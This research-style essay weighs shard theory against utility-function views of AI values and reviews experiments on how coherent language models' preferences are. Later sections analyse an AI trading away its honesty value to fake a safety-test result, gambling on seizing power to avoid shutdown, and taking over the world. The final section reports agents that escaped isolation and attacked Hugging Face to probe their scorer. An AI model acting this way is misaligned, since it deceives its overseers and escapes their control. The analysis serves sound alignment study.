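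One commenter thought Ngo's account described this kind of training better than it described self-reflection. Ngo replied that it seemed to describe human reflection well, and asked why AIs should be different. The commenter answered that an AI that suddenly gained the power to modify itself might change its values for idiosyncratic reasons, without the safeguards that people have.

### Would anything except a utility function last?

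Wei Dai had a more basic worry about shard theory. He wrote that utility functions are "the only reflectively stable carrier of value that we know of". Researchers know why an agent with a utility function would keep it and build other agents that share it, but they don't know what agents with other kinds of values would do in the long run. He couldn't see why people had stopped caring about this. In *contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*, Soares made a related complaint about Turner's story.

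The argument for keeping a utility function is short. Suppose an AI that maximizes diamonds expects to make 80 of them. If it rewrote itself to maximize staples, it would make 300 staples and 5 diamonds. It judges the change by its current function, so it declines. In general, if p is the best plan by a function u, and q is the best plan by another function w, then

EU_u(p) ≥ EU_u(q)

because p is by definition at least as good as q when judged by u. The argument assumes that nobody rewards or punishes the AI for which function it has. A system of contextual values has no equivalent guarantee, because the values that judge a change in one situation may not be the ones that judge it in the next.

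The defender of shard theory who had discussed transformers agreed that how learned systems reflect is "a major open question", and was studying how language models reflect on and modify themselves, but doubted that the answer was to reach a perfect, permanent set of values, since people don't form or hold values like that. Wei Dai didn't want to build an AI with fixed values either, at least in anything like present circumstances. He objected that the new approach hadn't dealt with the reason people originally studied utility functions.

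Another participant said that reflective stability had led them to reject utility functions. Bargains under Nash's rule can help explain why. Suppose a system must spend the day on dogs or on diamonds, and prefers tossing a coin to choosing either outright. The coin comes up dogs. If the system now decides afresh, it prefers another toss to a certain day on dogs, so it never gets started. A utility maximizer avoids this because it never ranks a toss above both options. But the system could also avoid it by sticking to the policy it chose before the toss. Decision theorists call such an agent updateless.

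Wei Dai asked whether this was only a dispute about words, since the best-known updateless theory still uses utility functions. A third participant replied that the usual reason for using expected utility is that an agent's many decisions have to be consistent with one another. An updateless agent makes a single decision about its whole policy, so its preferences don't have to take that form. A lasting compromise might therefore be reflectively stable, but the participant who proposed giving up utility functions admitted that doing so made things "very messy and confusing". An agent with contextual values would also have to follow the policy when the values that favoured it were inactive.

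### What a proof would have to show

To prove that a compromise was stable, someone would have to show that no value could gain control and use it to end the compromise. With the simple scoring rule for contextual values, that means

Σ bᵢ(c) · vᵢ(keep) ≥ Σ bᵢ(c) · vᵢ(e)

for every situation c in which the system can modify itself and every change e that it could make there. As before, bᵢ(c) is how strongly value i bids in that situation, and vᵢ is how much it favours the outcome.

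The doughnut agent shows how demanding this is. Suppose a change to its values would gain 3 units for its appetite and lose 20 for its value for thinness. When a doughnut is in the next room, the bids are 5 to 1 in favor of appetite, so the change scores 15 − 20 = −5 and the agent rejects it. When a doughnut is in the same room, the bids are 10 to 1, so the change scores 30 − 20 = 10 and the agent accepts it. Unless some safeguard blocks the change, a compromise that is stable in one situation can fail in another.

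The proof would also have to cover later versions of the system. Learning changes both the bids and what each value favours, so the inequality would have to hold after every update the system was likely to receive. The system would have to give any successors it built the same arrangement. The values would also have to keep separate influence throughout, because a system that had already merged them could pass the test easily.

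Later work offers some help with the first step, which is to find a reason to reflect on values without merging them. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) studies agents who can make their values more precise before they act. In its example, an arborist and a baker both claim a rare orange and think that any gain for one is a loss for the other. On reflection, the arborist realizes she wants the seeds, and the baker realizes he wants the rind for its zest.

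For example, if the arborist values the fruit with its seeds at 9 and the rind at 1, and the baker values them the other way round, cutting the orange in half gives each 5. Giving the arborist the fruit and the baker the rind gives each 9. London and Mohseni prove that, under quite general conditions, an agent gains on average by refining its values in this way. They also show that when two parties do so before a Nash bargain, both tend to benefit.

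Refinement is nearly the opposite of systematization. The parties divide a vague option into more precise ones and find a better trade, without either having to accept a broader value that covers both of theirs. London and Mohseni also discuss the philosopher Isaac Levi's theory of value structures, in which an agent rules out options that do badly under every weighting of its values, then uses further values to choose among the rest. Some of the resulting choices fit no utility function. London and Mohseni argue that refinement would help such agents too.

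These results leave most of the proof undone. London and Mohseni's main model gives each agent a complete ranking of all possibilities, including those it hasn't yet thought about, so reflection only reveals more of that ranking. They distinguish this from cases in which an experience transforms the agent. They also don't consider a party that is inactive while the others bargain, or a party that can delete another. Petersen's choice rule lets an agent avoid dominated plans without completing its preferences, but it doesn't protect the separate values either.

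### When the picture of the world changes

Even a proof that covered every edit would depend on the values keeping their meaning. Ngo and Ruthenis disagreed about this using the example of someone who wants a particular gear in a machine to turn once a minute. Ruthenis argued that learning what the machine does wouldn't change this value, as long as the person already understood the gear. Ngo replied that the person might come to care about whichever gear moves the piston, and accept a replacement. If the gear repaired itself by constantly swapping old atoms for new ones, "this gear" might no longer have a clear meaning, while "the gear that moves the piston" still would.

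Ruthenis counted this as learning what one had valued all along, which is possible only for an agent that can't read its own values directly. An AI that had to infer its values from its behaviour could easily learn about them this way. On AXRP, Pope said that ChatGPT is often completely wrong about how it thinks, though its answers are still some evidence.

Turner's robot faces the same problem when it discovers that it runs on a server farm. Its value for being near diamonds now needs a new meaning for "near me", and there are several candidates:

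| New meaning of "near me" | When the value is active | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Near the robot's camera | As before | Sending the robot to the diamonds |
| Near the computers | When diamonds could reach the server farm | Shipping diamonds to the farm |
| Nothing, as the AI has no single location | Never | Nothing |

The meaning determines what happens to the bargain. Under the first meaning, the old terms could remain. Under the second, the value would start to compete for transport, perhaps with values it had never conflicted with before. Under the third, it would have no influence even without a deal, so the other values would gain nothing from concessions to it.

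A utility function could have the same problem. If the AI maximized the number of diamonds within a metre of itself, the discovery would leave it unsure what to count. The argument that a maximizer keeps its utility function depends on the function still applying to the world as the maximizer now understands it. The advantage of utility functions that Wei Dai raises in his challenge is therefore real, but smaller for a system whose concepts are still changing.

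Contextual values could bargain over the new meaning itself. For example, the robot's value for acquiring diamonds would favour the meaning that diverted the least effort from mining, which would leave its value for being near diamonds permanently inactive. The latter might be unable to resist, because it would be unclear when it should be active until the meaning was settled.

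## Do people or present AI systems show a lasting compromise?

Proponents of shard theory say people are the only known example of general intelligence whose many values haven't merged into one. A typical adult spends decades caring about family, comfort, friends, status and fairness, and thinking about these values seldom reduces them to a single aim.

This shows that several values can survive together for a long time, but not that they have reached a lasting compromise, since people reopen the arrangement whenever they break a diet or neglect a friend for work. A value can also survive without any compromise because the person can't remove it, just as a nail-biting habit can last until someone is eighty.

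### Birth rates

Commenters under Nate Soares's post disagreed about whether smarter people would stop having children, and they drew opposite lessons from the same history. One stressed that the great majority of people in rich countries haven't given up having children for the sake of their education. The commenter took this as evidence against the most pessimistic view of AI, which is that a system trained to care about people would almost certainly end up not caring about them at all.

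The other commenter stressed how much other values had won. Religions that encouraged large families have lost influence, and new technology lets people separate things that used to come together, such as sex and children. Some people have extended their wish to prevent suffering so far that they think nobody should have children, although that wish once helped to protect children. A population that stays below replacement shrinks with each generation and eventually dies out. The commenter was answering only the question about people, not defending the pessimistic view of AI.

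The first commenter replied that an average birth rate below replacement leads to extinction only if everyone is below replacement. A calculation supports this. Suppose nine women in ten have 1.4 children on average, one in ten has 3, and daughters have as many children as their mothers did. The overall average is 1.56, well below the 2.1 that keeps a population constant. After three generations the population is 56% of its original size, but by the seventh it is larger than at the start, because nearly everyone then comes from the large families. The population falls and recovers without any of these women changing her mind, so neither change shows how values compete inside one person.

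Birth rates may be falling without any change in people's values. *The 2nd demographic transition*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes one theory in which better careers have made each hour of a parent's time more valuable, and people have more exciting ways to spend their leisure. Suppose a couple values a first child at 20, a second at 14, a third at 9 and a fourth at 5. With the same utility function, they will have four children if the time and money for each child could otherwise get them something worth 4, but only two if it could get them something worth 10.

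The theory also holds that richer parents find it cheaper to improve their children's lives than to have more children. If so, births could fall even though parents care about children as much as ever. The causes are still in dispute. *Huemer on Natalism*, a blog commentary, claims that in the United States income by itself seems to raise fertility and that education lowers it. Education might change what people value, or it might give them more to lose by staying at home.

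### Top-down learning and inherited values

Shard theory could also be wrong about how people acquire their values. *Shard Theory* asks whether the theory is true for humans by comparing it with what psychologists know about learning. The theory's emphasis on context resembles conditioning, which Ivan Pavlov came across in the 1890s while measuring how much dogs salivated when he fed them powdered meat. The dogs also salivated at the footsteps of the assistant who brought the food, because the sound had become a cue, much as the sight of a pouch becomes a cue for reaching.

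The essay criticises shard theory for not addressing top-down influences, which may make the learning of values less local in the brain. An influence is top-down when general knowledge or expectations shape a particular response. For example, someone who reads that their favourite fish is full of mercury may stop wanting it at any restaurant, without ever having had a bad meal. If much human learning works like this, one new belief can change many contextual values at once. The values would then be less independent than the parties to a bargain, and their balance might come from a shared influence rather than a compromise. Pope allows for values that operate during abstract thought, but he would need to explain how they affect so many situations at once.

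Another criticism concerns heritability, the share of the differences among people that is associated with genetic differences. Pope and Turner assume that most of the brain's circuits start out more or less random and acquire their function by learning. One critic considers this too close to the idea of the mind as a blank slate, and cites a 2015 analysis of twin studies that covered 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs of twins. Average heritability was 0.49, and growing up in the same family usually made very little difference. The critic puts the heritability of political values at about 40%, and religious belief, taste in food and vegetarianism are also heritable to some degree.

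Pope and Turner argued that genes can't directly make people afraid of death, because the brain has to learn the concept of death and probably doesn't store it in a predictable place. The critic answered that genes can't scan a finished heart or retina either, yet they build both. This answer seems to miss the point about location, since a heart develops in the same position in nearly every body and a learned concept may not.

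Heritable values are also compatible with learning. The critic himself attributes inherited differences in addiction to differences in the brain's reward systems. Similarly, a child whose sugar circuit responded more strongly would learn to value juice more, and that value would be heritable even though no gene represented juice. The small effect of a shared upbringing is harder for the theory to explain. Two children in one home encounter many of the same parents, rules and drinks, so one would expect them to learn similar values. A shard theorist would have to rely more on differences in their reward circuits, or on experiences that siblings don't share.

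Heritability bears on where the balance among human values comes from. Evolution may have adjusted that balance over thousands of generations by selecting against people in whom one appetite displaced everything else. In that case, its stability in people would be weak evidence about a network that acquired all its values in a single training run.

### What people can't do to themselves

Even if shard theory is right about people, they can't rewrite themselves the way Turner's imagined AI can. Someone who wanted to stop caring about their friends would have to neglect them for years, and a phone call from one of them could revive the old feeling at any time.

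Other people also help to enforce the arrangement. Courts, employers and spouses punish a person who acts on one value at the expense of the others, even while the neglected value is inactive in that person. One commenter under Soares's post thought human morality was inconsistent because people had never learned to care about others as such, only to appear trustworthy to likely partners. If that is even partly right, much of the human compromise depends on having partners, and Turner's AI has none left by the time of the values handshake.

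Social life can also push people towards consistency. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, argue that nobody can trust an agent, human or artificial, whose choice in one situation gives no clue to its choice in another. A person with conflicting values therefore has a reason to behave more consistently than those values alone would lead them to. As a result, observers can't easily tell how much of a person's behaviour reflects a compromise among their values and how much reflects social pressure.

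### What each hypothesis predicts

AI systems are easier to test in this respect. Researchers can ask a model the same question thousands of times and change the setting at will. The main hypotheses lead to different expectations:

| Hypothesis | Same question, same setting | Same question, new setting | One option improves |
|---|---|---|---|
| One utility function | Same choice | Same choice | The model never chooses it less often |
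| Compromise among contextual values | Same choice | The choice may change, and the setting predicts how | The model never chooses it less often in that setting, if all the active values favour the improvement |
| Noise | The choice varies | The choice varies without any pattern | The model sometimes chooses it less often |

The differences are less clear in practice. A maximizer may waver between two options that it values almost equally, and a compromise may include an agreement to toss a coin. A new setting can also change the likely results of an action. For example, carrying an umbrella only on wet days isn't evidence of several values, because an umbrella is more useful in the rain.

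In an early test from 2023, Turner and colleagues studied a very simple network that other researchers had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, and the layout of the maze helped predict which. The team also found eleven channels inside the network that tracked the cheese's position, and they could partly redirect the network by changing them.

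The maze experiment was evidence that training can produce goals whose influence depends on context, as shard theory claims. It didn't show a bargain, in which the network would give up cheese in one maze in return for reaching the corner in another. The study is now mainly of historical interest, because researchers can put similar questions to models that understand language.

### Choices that fit a utility function

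In 2025, Mazeika and colleagues reported that large language models have something like a utility function. They had each model choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 510, which covered 30 categories, including personal finances, global politics and human well-being. A single utility function represented the choices well. The choices were stable when repeated, and transitive, meaning that a model that preferred A to B and B to C also preferred A to C. Larger, more capable models made more coherent choices.

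If this trend reflects how values develop, it counts against the strong thesis, because training alone would be making the models' values more unified before they could rewrite themselves and without anything like a values handshake.

But a plain choice between two statements reveals little about values that depend on context. Someone who questioned the doughnut agent only in unremarkable rooms might also conclude that it had one fixed utility function. The statements in Mazeika's list covered different subjects and could have activated different values, so the context wasn't entirely constant. Still, the models weren't given the same choice in the middle of different tasks.

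Ajayi and colleagues also object that fitting a utility function to a fixed list of choices proves little, which is similar to Pope's remark about the brick. Checking whether a model's preferences carry over to outcomes that weren't on the list is a better test of whether its values are coherent.

### Seven steps on a ladder

To make such a test, the researchers turned statements from Mazeika's list into seven-step ladders. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three worse and three better versions of each statement, with the original in the middle. Only one property was supposed to change along each ladder. In the instructions' example, a generator's quality went from poor to excellent. The researchers left out subjects in which more isn't clearly better, such as careers and video games.

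OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then checked 146 ladders, and 100 passed. For a ladder to pass, GPT-5.5 had to pick the better of two steps in at least 95% of comparisons and put all seven shuffled steps in the right order. It also checked whether anything other than the chosen property seemed to have changed.

Each step then competed with the same 30 alternatives from other ladders' subjects. A model made every comparison 20 times, half of them with the order reversed, which comes to 4,200 choices per ladder and about 420,000 for all 100. One ladder set against one alternative produces seven win rates. They are in order if

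p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p₇

where pₜ is how often the model chose step t. A series that reaches 0.50 at the fourth step and slips to 0.48 at the fifth fails, even if it rises everywhere else. The researchers call the share of series that pass strict monotonicity.

On average across 16 model configurations, only 59.5% of the series passed. The models chose the better of two steps on the same ladder about 97% of the time, so they could generally tell which step was better. But they applied that judgement inconsistently when the alternative was about something else.

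Six models took the test both with and without reasoning (working through the question before answering). The table also gives the share of series in which a statistical test found a clear trend across the steps.

| Model | In order, without reasoning | In order, with reasoning | Clear trend, without reasoning | Clear trend, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
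| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

The measure is strict, because one small dip anywhere fails the whole series. If each of the six moves up a ladder had an independent 10% chance of producing a dip, only 53% of series would pass. If dips are again independent and equally likely at each move, Nano's score without reasoning corresponds to a dip at about one move in five, and its score with reasoning to about one in twelve.

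Pure noise can't explain the results either. Seven different win rates in random order would be in the right order only once in 5,040 times. The researchers also fitted a formula to 80% of the comparisons for each ladder and used it to predict the rest:

P(step chosen) = σ(α + β(t − 4) + γ)

Here t is the number of the step, γ measures how easily the ladder's statements beat a particular alternative, α is the starting point, and σ turns the total into a probability. The key coefficient is β, the effect of moving up one step. Given one comparison in which the model chose the step and one in which it chose the alternative, the formula gave the first a higher probability 91.8% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the step numbers, this fell to 66.4%. The models therefore responded to the improvements, but not reliably enough to keep the steps in order.

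### What size and reasoning changed

Coherence didn't rise steadily with size. In the GPT-5.4 family, Mini scored higher than both the smaller Nano and the larger standard model, with and without reasoning. Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-3B, two small models without a reasoning mode, scored 60.0% and 58.2%, about the same as the standard GPT-5.4 with reasoning.

This result fits poorly with Mazeika's finding, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of model size. Developers often train small models to imitate larger ones, a method called distillation, and Ajayi and colleagues suspect that this may itself make values more coherent. In addition, six of their 16 configurations came from the GPT-5.4 family.

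Later training may matter more than size. The lowest score, 10.1%, came from GLM-4.5 Base, which was trained only to predict text. GLM-4.5 Hybrid scored 79.5% without reasoning. The two scores aren't fully comparable, because the researchers measured the base model differently, using the probability it gave to each answer. Probabilities can reveal small dips that don't show up when a model gives the same answer every time.

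Reasoning raised the score of every model except GLM-4.5 Hybrid, and Nano's rose the most. Some of this gain may be less meaningful than it looks, because a series also passes if it never rises. A model that preferred the alternative to all seven steps every time would get a perfect score while ignoring every improvement. Claude Opus 4.6, which had the highest score, also had notably flat win rates. In all six models, reasoning reduced the share of series with a clear trend. The models may have settled more firmly on one side of each comparison, so that improvements to a step made less difference.

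Such firmness can be reasonable, since someone might prefer the end of a war to any generator, however good. But it means a higher score doesn't necessarily reflect a more accurate weighing of small improvements.

The researchers think that reasoning brings out structure a model already has rather than creating it. They note that reasoning helped least on the subjects where models were already least consistent. Among the GPT-5.4 models, however, the one that started lowest gained the most, so the evidence is mixed.

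A shard theorist could explain the gains differently. While a model compares options, it may bring up considerations that wouldn't have affected an immediate answer, and these could activate more of its values. Its choice would then take more values into account and might depend less on the wording of the question. But reasoning about a question doesn't change the model's weights, so the values start the next conversation at the same strengths. Longer reasoning could therefore make individual choices look more like a maximizer's without permanently consolidating the values.

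### Why inconsistency isn't a compromise

Failure rates varied by subject. With reasoning, an average of 89% of series about life and species passed, compared with 39% of those about personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues argue that simple noise would have affected all subjects alike. They suggest that models are reproducing disagreements in the texts they learned from, and describe the result as "inherited distributional regularity" more than coherent valuation.

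This is some evidence that the variation depends on the subject, but it rests on few examples. The test had four ladders on life and species, three on personal freedom and only one on religion, another subject where models did badly. Noise could also affect some subjects more than others, because a small disturbance can reverse a choice between options of nearly equal value. Even a slightly noisy maximizer would fail more often on subjects with many such choices.

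We would also expect a compromise to pass these ladders. Suppose several values affect how a model compares a generator with a tax cut, and an excellent generator is better than a poor one on all of them. Improving the generator then doesn't count against it on any of those values. Under the simple scoring rule for contextual values, the generator's score can only rise, as long as the bids stay the same. Most of the failures are therefore as hard to explain with a well-kept compromise as with a utility function.

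But the bids might not stay the same. Suppose the fourth step of a ladder describes a reliable clinic, and the fifth describes a better one with robot surgeons. The new wording could activate a value for caution about machines, and the model might then choose the clinic less often. This would be a real effect of context. To show it, researchers would have to predict which words activate the value, then find the same effect on ladders they hadn't used to make the prediction.

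Gaps in preferences could also produce failures. If a model can't rank either clinic against cheaper train fares, it may choose the ordinary clinic over the fares in one conversation and the fares over the better clinic in another. Each choice is acceptable on its own, but together they favor the ordinary clinic over the better one. Petersen's rule uses memory to prevent such combinations, but a model that makes each comparison separately can't remember what it turned down before.

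The researchers suggest that models are sensitive to superficial features of the question. They set the models to give their most likely answer each time, so random word choice had little effect, and win rates were usually close to 0 or 1. A model might repeatedly reject the fifth step because of one word. That reaction would technically count as a contextual value, but it is poorly suited to bargaining because it doesn't favour any particular state of the world.

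A better experiment would put the same choice into different settings and vary the wording within each. Researchers might ask a model to choose between shorter hospital waits and lower costs, using ten wordings in a conversation about patients and ten in one about budgets. If it chose shorter waits about 90% of the time in both, its preference would look like part of a single utility function. If it chose them 90% of the time when talking about patients and 20% when talking about budgets, whatever the wording, that would suggest contextual values. If its choices changed more with the wording than with the setting, the differences would probably be superficial.

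Even the result that suggested contextual values wouldn't show that those values had reached a compromise. To show one, the model would also have to give up something in one setting for the sake of a value active mainly in the other. For example, it might accept a longer wait today if the savings paid for a new ward next year, but not if they paid for something unrelated to patients. It would also have to keep to this when given a better immediate offer. Neither Mazeika's experiment nor the ladders tested for such exchanges.

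### Short answers and long ones

In an earlier study, *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2025) compared the values that models expressed in brief choices with those they expressed in longer written arguments. They studied five small models, with seven to nine billion weights each, before and after alignment, which is the further training that developers use to bring a model's answers closer to what people want.

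For the short answers, they used 1,360 everyday dilemmas covering 301 values. In one, Emma has to decide whether to reveal the state of her health, which fits honesty and courage, or keep it secret, which fits privacy and independence. To estimate how strongly a model favoured each value, the researchers used a method for rating players in team games. They treated each action as a team of values. When the model chooses an action, the ratings of that action's values go up and those of the other action's values go down.

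For the long answers, the models had to write 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with those based on the values they preferred most. Another model, GPT-4o, identified the values in each argument, and a value counted as stronger the earlier it appeared. If privacy first came up in the second of ten arguments on one dilemma and in the fourth of ten on another, its average position would be 0.3.

The preferences inferred from short answers correlated only weakly with those inferred from long ones, though alignment improved the match modestly. Lists of 5 arguments agreed less with lists of 10 and 20 than those longer lists agreed with each other. Models were more consistent on everyday dilemmas than on public issues such as crime and automation.

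The weak match between short and long answers could occur even if the values hadn't changed, because the two methods measure preferences differently and both are imprecise. If each method's results had a correlation of 0.6 with a perfectly stable preference, and their errors were unrelated, the two sets of results would correlate at only 0.36.

Comparing lists of different lengths avoids part of this problem, because the researchers measured all the lists in the same way. They also had each model write ten long answers to the same prompts, with some randomness in word choice, to see how much the order of values varied when the length stayed the same. One model, OLMo, showed little consistency even then, which may help explain why its short and long answers matched so poorly.

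For the other models, length may have had an effect of its own, but it isn't obvious why a value such as privacy would be more active in a list of 5 arguments than in a list of 20. A model writing 20 arguments must also include points it could have left out of a list of 5, and fitting them in could change the order even if its preferences stayed the same.

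## Would a system with a lasting compromise be safer?

A compromise among an AI's values can last without being good for people. For example, an AI could keep a stable compromise among diamonds, staples and power, and treat people as a source of materials. People would be far safer with an AI that merged its values into one utility function that gives human welfare most of the weight.

A familiar fear is that a maximizer would turn a small error in the function it maximizes into a disaster, and this can make any AI without such a function look safe. Turner's hope for safety is more careful. It depends on how values influence plans and doesn't require the values to stay separate forever.

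### The mother's two choices

Turner imagines a mother whose son has been getting into trouble at school. She can make him care about working hard, or she can make him care about doing whatever she would judge to be hard work. If he cares about her judgement and is clever enough, he will look for the plan she would rate highest, and that plan may be to fool her. She could rely on him only if she correctly judged every plan he could think of.

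The best-rated plan is likely to be overrated even when nobody intends to deceive. Suppose all the boy's plans are equally good, but each of his mother's ratings has a random error with a standard deviation of one point. On average, the best-rated of 10 plans is overrated by about 1.5 points, the best of 1,000 by 3.2 and the best of a million by 4.9. Researchers call this the optimizer's curse.

A boy who cares about working hard isn't trying to get a high rating. His value for hard work affects what he thinks about next, so it steers him away from looking for loopholes. Turner expects the same of a reflective AI that values diamonds. Such an AI could in principle simulate a hostile superintelligence that talked it into a worthless plan, but it can predict that running the simulation would lead to fewer diamonds, so its value for diamonds counts against running it. The AI will still misjudge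 some plans, but it has no motive to seek them out.

Turner concludes that values can be "nonrobust", meaning that they needn't give sensible answers in every possible situation. For example, a student who cares slightly more about grades and one who cares slightly more about learning will probably both do well at school. He also describes a man who is kind everywhere except in one holiday home, where he becomes abusive. If the man knows this and isn't already in the home, he will stay away and try to change.

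By this argument, a value that favours people could improve many of an AI's plans even if it were imprecise and fairly weak. Suppose an AI's value for diamonds has a strength of 10, its value for people has a strength of 1, and sparing a town scores 50 on the value for people. A mine under the town would destroy it but produce 100 diamonds, for a score of 10 × 100 = 1,000. A mine in the desert would spare the town and produce 98 diamonds, for a score of 980 + 50 = 1,030, so the AI would dig in the desert. If the desert mine produced only 90 diamonds, it would score 900 + 50 = 950, and the AI would dig under the town.

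A weak value for people can therefore prevent harm that an AI can avoid without giving up much else it values, and this might be a large share of all the harm it could do. It doesn't protect people who are in the way of something the AI strongly wants for other reasons. Turner doesn't claim that it does, and he says a superintelligent AI that mainly valued something like paperclips and didn't care about people would kill everyone.

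### When another value gains from the mistake

Turner explains why a value wouldn't lead an AI to seek plans that exploit errors in that same value. But in a system with several values, an error in one may favour a plan that serves another. For example, if the value for people scored cutting off a town's water as residents choosing to move, this error would favour a plan that empties the town to serve the diamond-value. The planner picks the plan with the highest total score, so it favours plans that the value for people scores too highly.

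This puts the value for people in much the same position as the mother. The AI's search for diamonds can exploit errors in that value, and the more plans the AI considers, the larger the errors it will find. The value for people would count against deliberately searching for such plans if it was active and the AI recognized what it was doing. But it is only a tenth as strong as the diamond-value, and a value's errors probably matter much more when a stronger rival controls the search than when the value itself does.

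### Could one honest value stop a lie?

A compromise might also make scheming harder. If the AI had a value against deception, that value would weigh against any plan to mislead the developers, but only if it was active when the AI made the plan. Training that rewards honest answers to customers might produce a value that is active in conversations with customers but not when the AI is working out how to pass a test.

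How often the value must be active depends on the kind of deception. Suppose it is active in 99 of every 100 planning sessions and always blocks dishonest plans when active. Over 500 sessions, the chance that it is inactive at least once is above 99%. A single inactive session could be enough for the system to do something irreversible, such as escape its developers' control.

The odds are reversed for a lie that the AI has to maintain. If the value is active in only one session in 100, but leads the AI to confess whenever it is active, the chance that the AI keeps its secret for 500 sessions is below 1%. Both calculations assume that the sessions are independent, but they might not be. If the AI thinks of the lie as test strategy, and the value responds only to what the AI regards as lying, the value might stay inactive in every session.

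The value must also be strong enough to block the deception. In a simple vote, other values can outweigh it. A veto would protect it better, but committee members with vetoes can gain by agreeing to give them up. Suppose each honest answer counts as 1 under the honesty value and a lie about a safety test counts as −20. A deal could have the AI tell one such lie in exchange for honestly answering 30 customers it would otherwise have flattered. The deal is a net gain of 10 under the honesty value, so the veto might be traded away, and the developers would then get a false test result.

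If an AI's value against deception is open to compromise, it would permit deception on favorable enough terms. Only a value that ruled out deception in every compromise would reliably prevent it. Such a value would be hard to reconcile with the AI's other values, which would give the AI a reason to weaken it or to act on the others while it was inactive.

### What the parties agree on

Values with very different aims may all be easier to satisfy if the AI survives and gains more resources. Suppose three values share 90 units of resources equally. The AI could try to seize more, with an even chance of ending up with 900 units or of losing everything when people shut it down. Each value's expected share would rise from 30 to 150, so the AI could favor the attempt without an exchange rate between the values.

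In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, the AI takes over the world while its values are still separate. Its growing power serves most of them, and none of them prevents the takeover.

Some values would weigh against the gamble. A value fully satisfied by 30 units would do worse under it, because it would have an even chance of getting nothing. A weak value might also weigh against the attempt if the AI expected its stronger values to get everything afterwards. But a value for human welfare might favour seizing power in order to do more good, if it concerned only results. A value that weighed against the seizure itself, whatever the AI planned to do with the power, would protect people better.

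### Wei Dai's objections

Wei Dai told Turner that he still couldn't see why AIs with contextual values would be safe. He worried, among other things, that such an AI might choose a bad utility function by mistake. Turner answered that the AI's values would lead it to reject any function it could foresee leading somewhere absurd, but this covers only foreseeable mistakes. If the AI had already taken over, people could no longer correct the mistakes it couldn't foresee.

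Even a compromise that worked well for the AI might be bad for people. Wei Dai asked whether the AI's values would match human ones exactly, including their relative strength, and if not, why the resulting utility function would be safe. In another discussion, he said that an AI that values people might have to care about them in exactly the right way to avoid various dystopias.

Turner replied to the second version by separating two claims. The first is that a value must survive a search for plans that exploit its flaws, which he rejected for the reasons illustrated by the mother and her son. The second is that the outcome for people may depend sensitively on many details of how the AI's kinder values affect its decisions, so the AI would have to learn many "niceness parameters". He found this plausible and thought it might be very hard to solve. He thought the two claims call for different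 research, and that talk of utility maximizers draws attention mostly to the first.

Wei Dai also thought competition could force AIs with contextual values to become more like optimizers before they were ready, or to build other AIs that were more competitive but riskier. He compared this to how people struggle to stop their own AI arms race. Turner doesn't seem to have answered this objection.

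The strength of this argument depends on how much an AI loses by compromising. In the example of wet and dry weeks, bargaining separately each week wasted 3.75 diamonds. Suppose a compromise reduced an AI's growth from 10% a year to 8%. If it started with the same resources as a rival that had a single goal and grew at 10%, the rival would have about 71% of their combined resources after 50 years and over 99% after 300. Nobody has measured this loss for a real system, and it could be zero or even a gain if merging too early leads to serious mistakes.

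### A seat at the table or a share of the future

One participant in the discussion thought that an AI with several objectives would be far safer than one with a single simple objective, because it would probably care about others at least a little. Wei Dai replied that human values might still get only a small share of the universe, leaving the future much worse than it could have been, which he considers a possible form of existential catastrophe.

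Turner answered that the more interests there are in the bargain, "the greater the chance that some of the interests are aligned". He also thought it would be much easier to get some of an AI's motives exactly right than all of them. To illustrate his first point, suppose each value has an independent 10% chance of favouring people, and all of an AI's values share control equally.

| Number of values | Chance that at least one favours people | Average share of control for values that favour people |
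|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% |
| 20 | 88% | 10% |

An AI with more values is more likely to leave people something, but the share they can expect is no larger. Someone who mainly wants people to survive has good reason to prefer twenty values to one, since even a twentieth of a powerful AI's resources might keep everyone alive and comfortable. For someone who cares about how much of the universe goes to what people value, the only benefit of the extra values is a lower risk of getting nothing.

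Having more values in the compromise also raises the chance that one of them is a badly distorted version of concern for people, such as a wish to keep them safe by confining them. If each value independently had a 2% chance of being distorted in this way, an AI with twenty values would have a 33% chance of containing at least one. Wei Dai asked Turner how an AI would correct such a value before its values became fixed, but got no specific answer.

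Wei Dai suspected that shard theory looked more promising than older approaches partly because it was less concrete, which made it harder to predict how it would fail. Turner called these great points and said he was still waiting to see whether the theory would run into an obvious obstacle. He added that he wasn't asking anyone to abandon other approaches.

### Agents that wanted to pass a test

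An AI may be able to cause harm even if its values never merge into one goal. One writer on the forum had stopped believing that capable AIs would maximize a utility function, but still considered AI an existential threat. The writer noted that people aren't maximizers either, yet they have goals, and some people seek power.

In July 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examines the agents' motives. OpenAI had been testing how well the agents could exploit software flaws, and had unintentionally given many of them impossible tasks. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined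 the attack.

The agents had already worked out how to produce the right answers. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had got them, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. An AI model analysed the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as interested in the scorer and judged this the main motive for around 60. It classified 21 as wanting to help other agents. Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check these classifications in detail.

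Agents with different tasks worked together on tools and access that might help them all, much as a system whose values have different ends might seek resources useful to all of them. The comparison is loose because these were separate agents rather than values inside one system.

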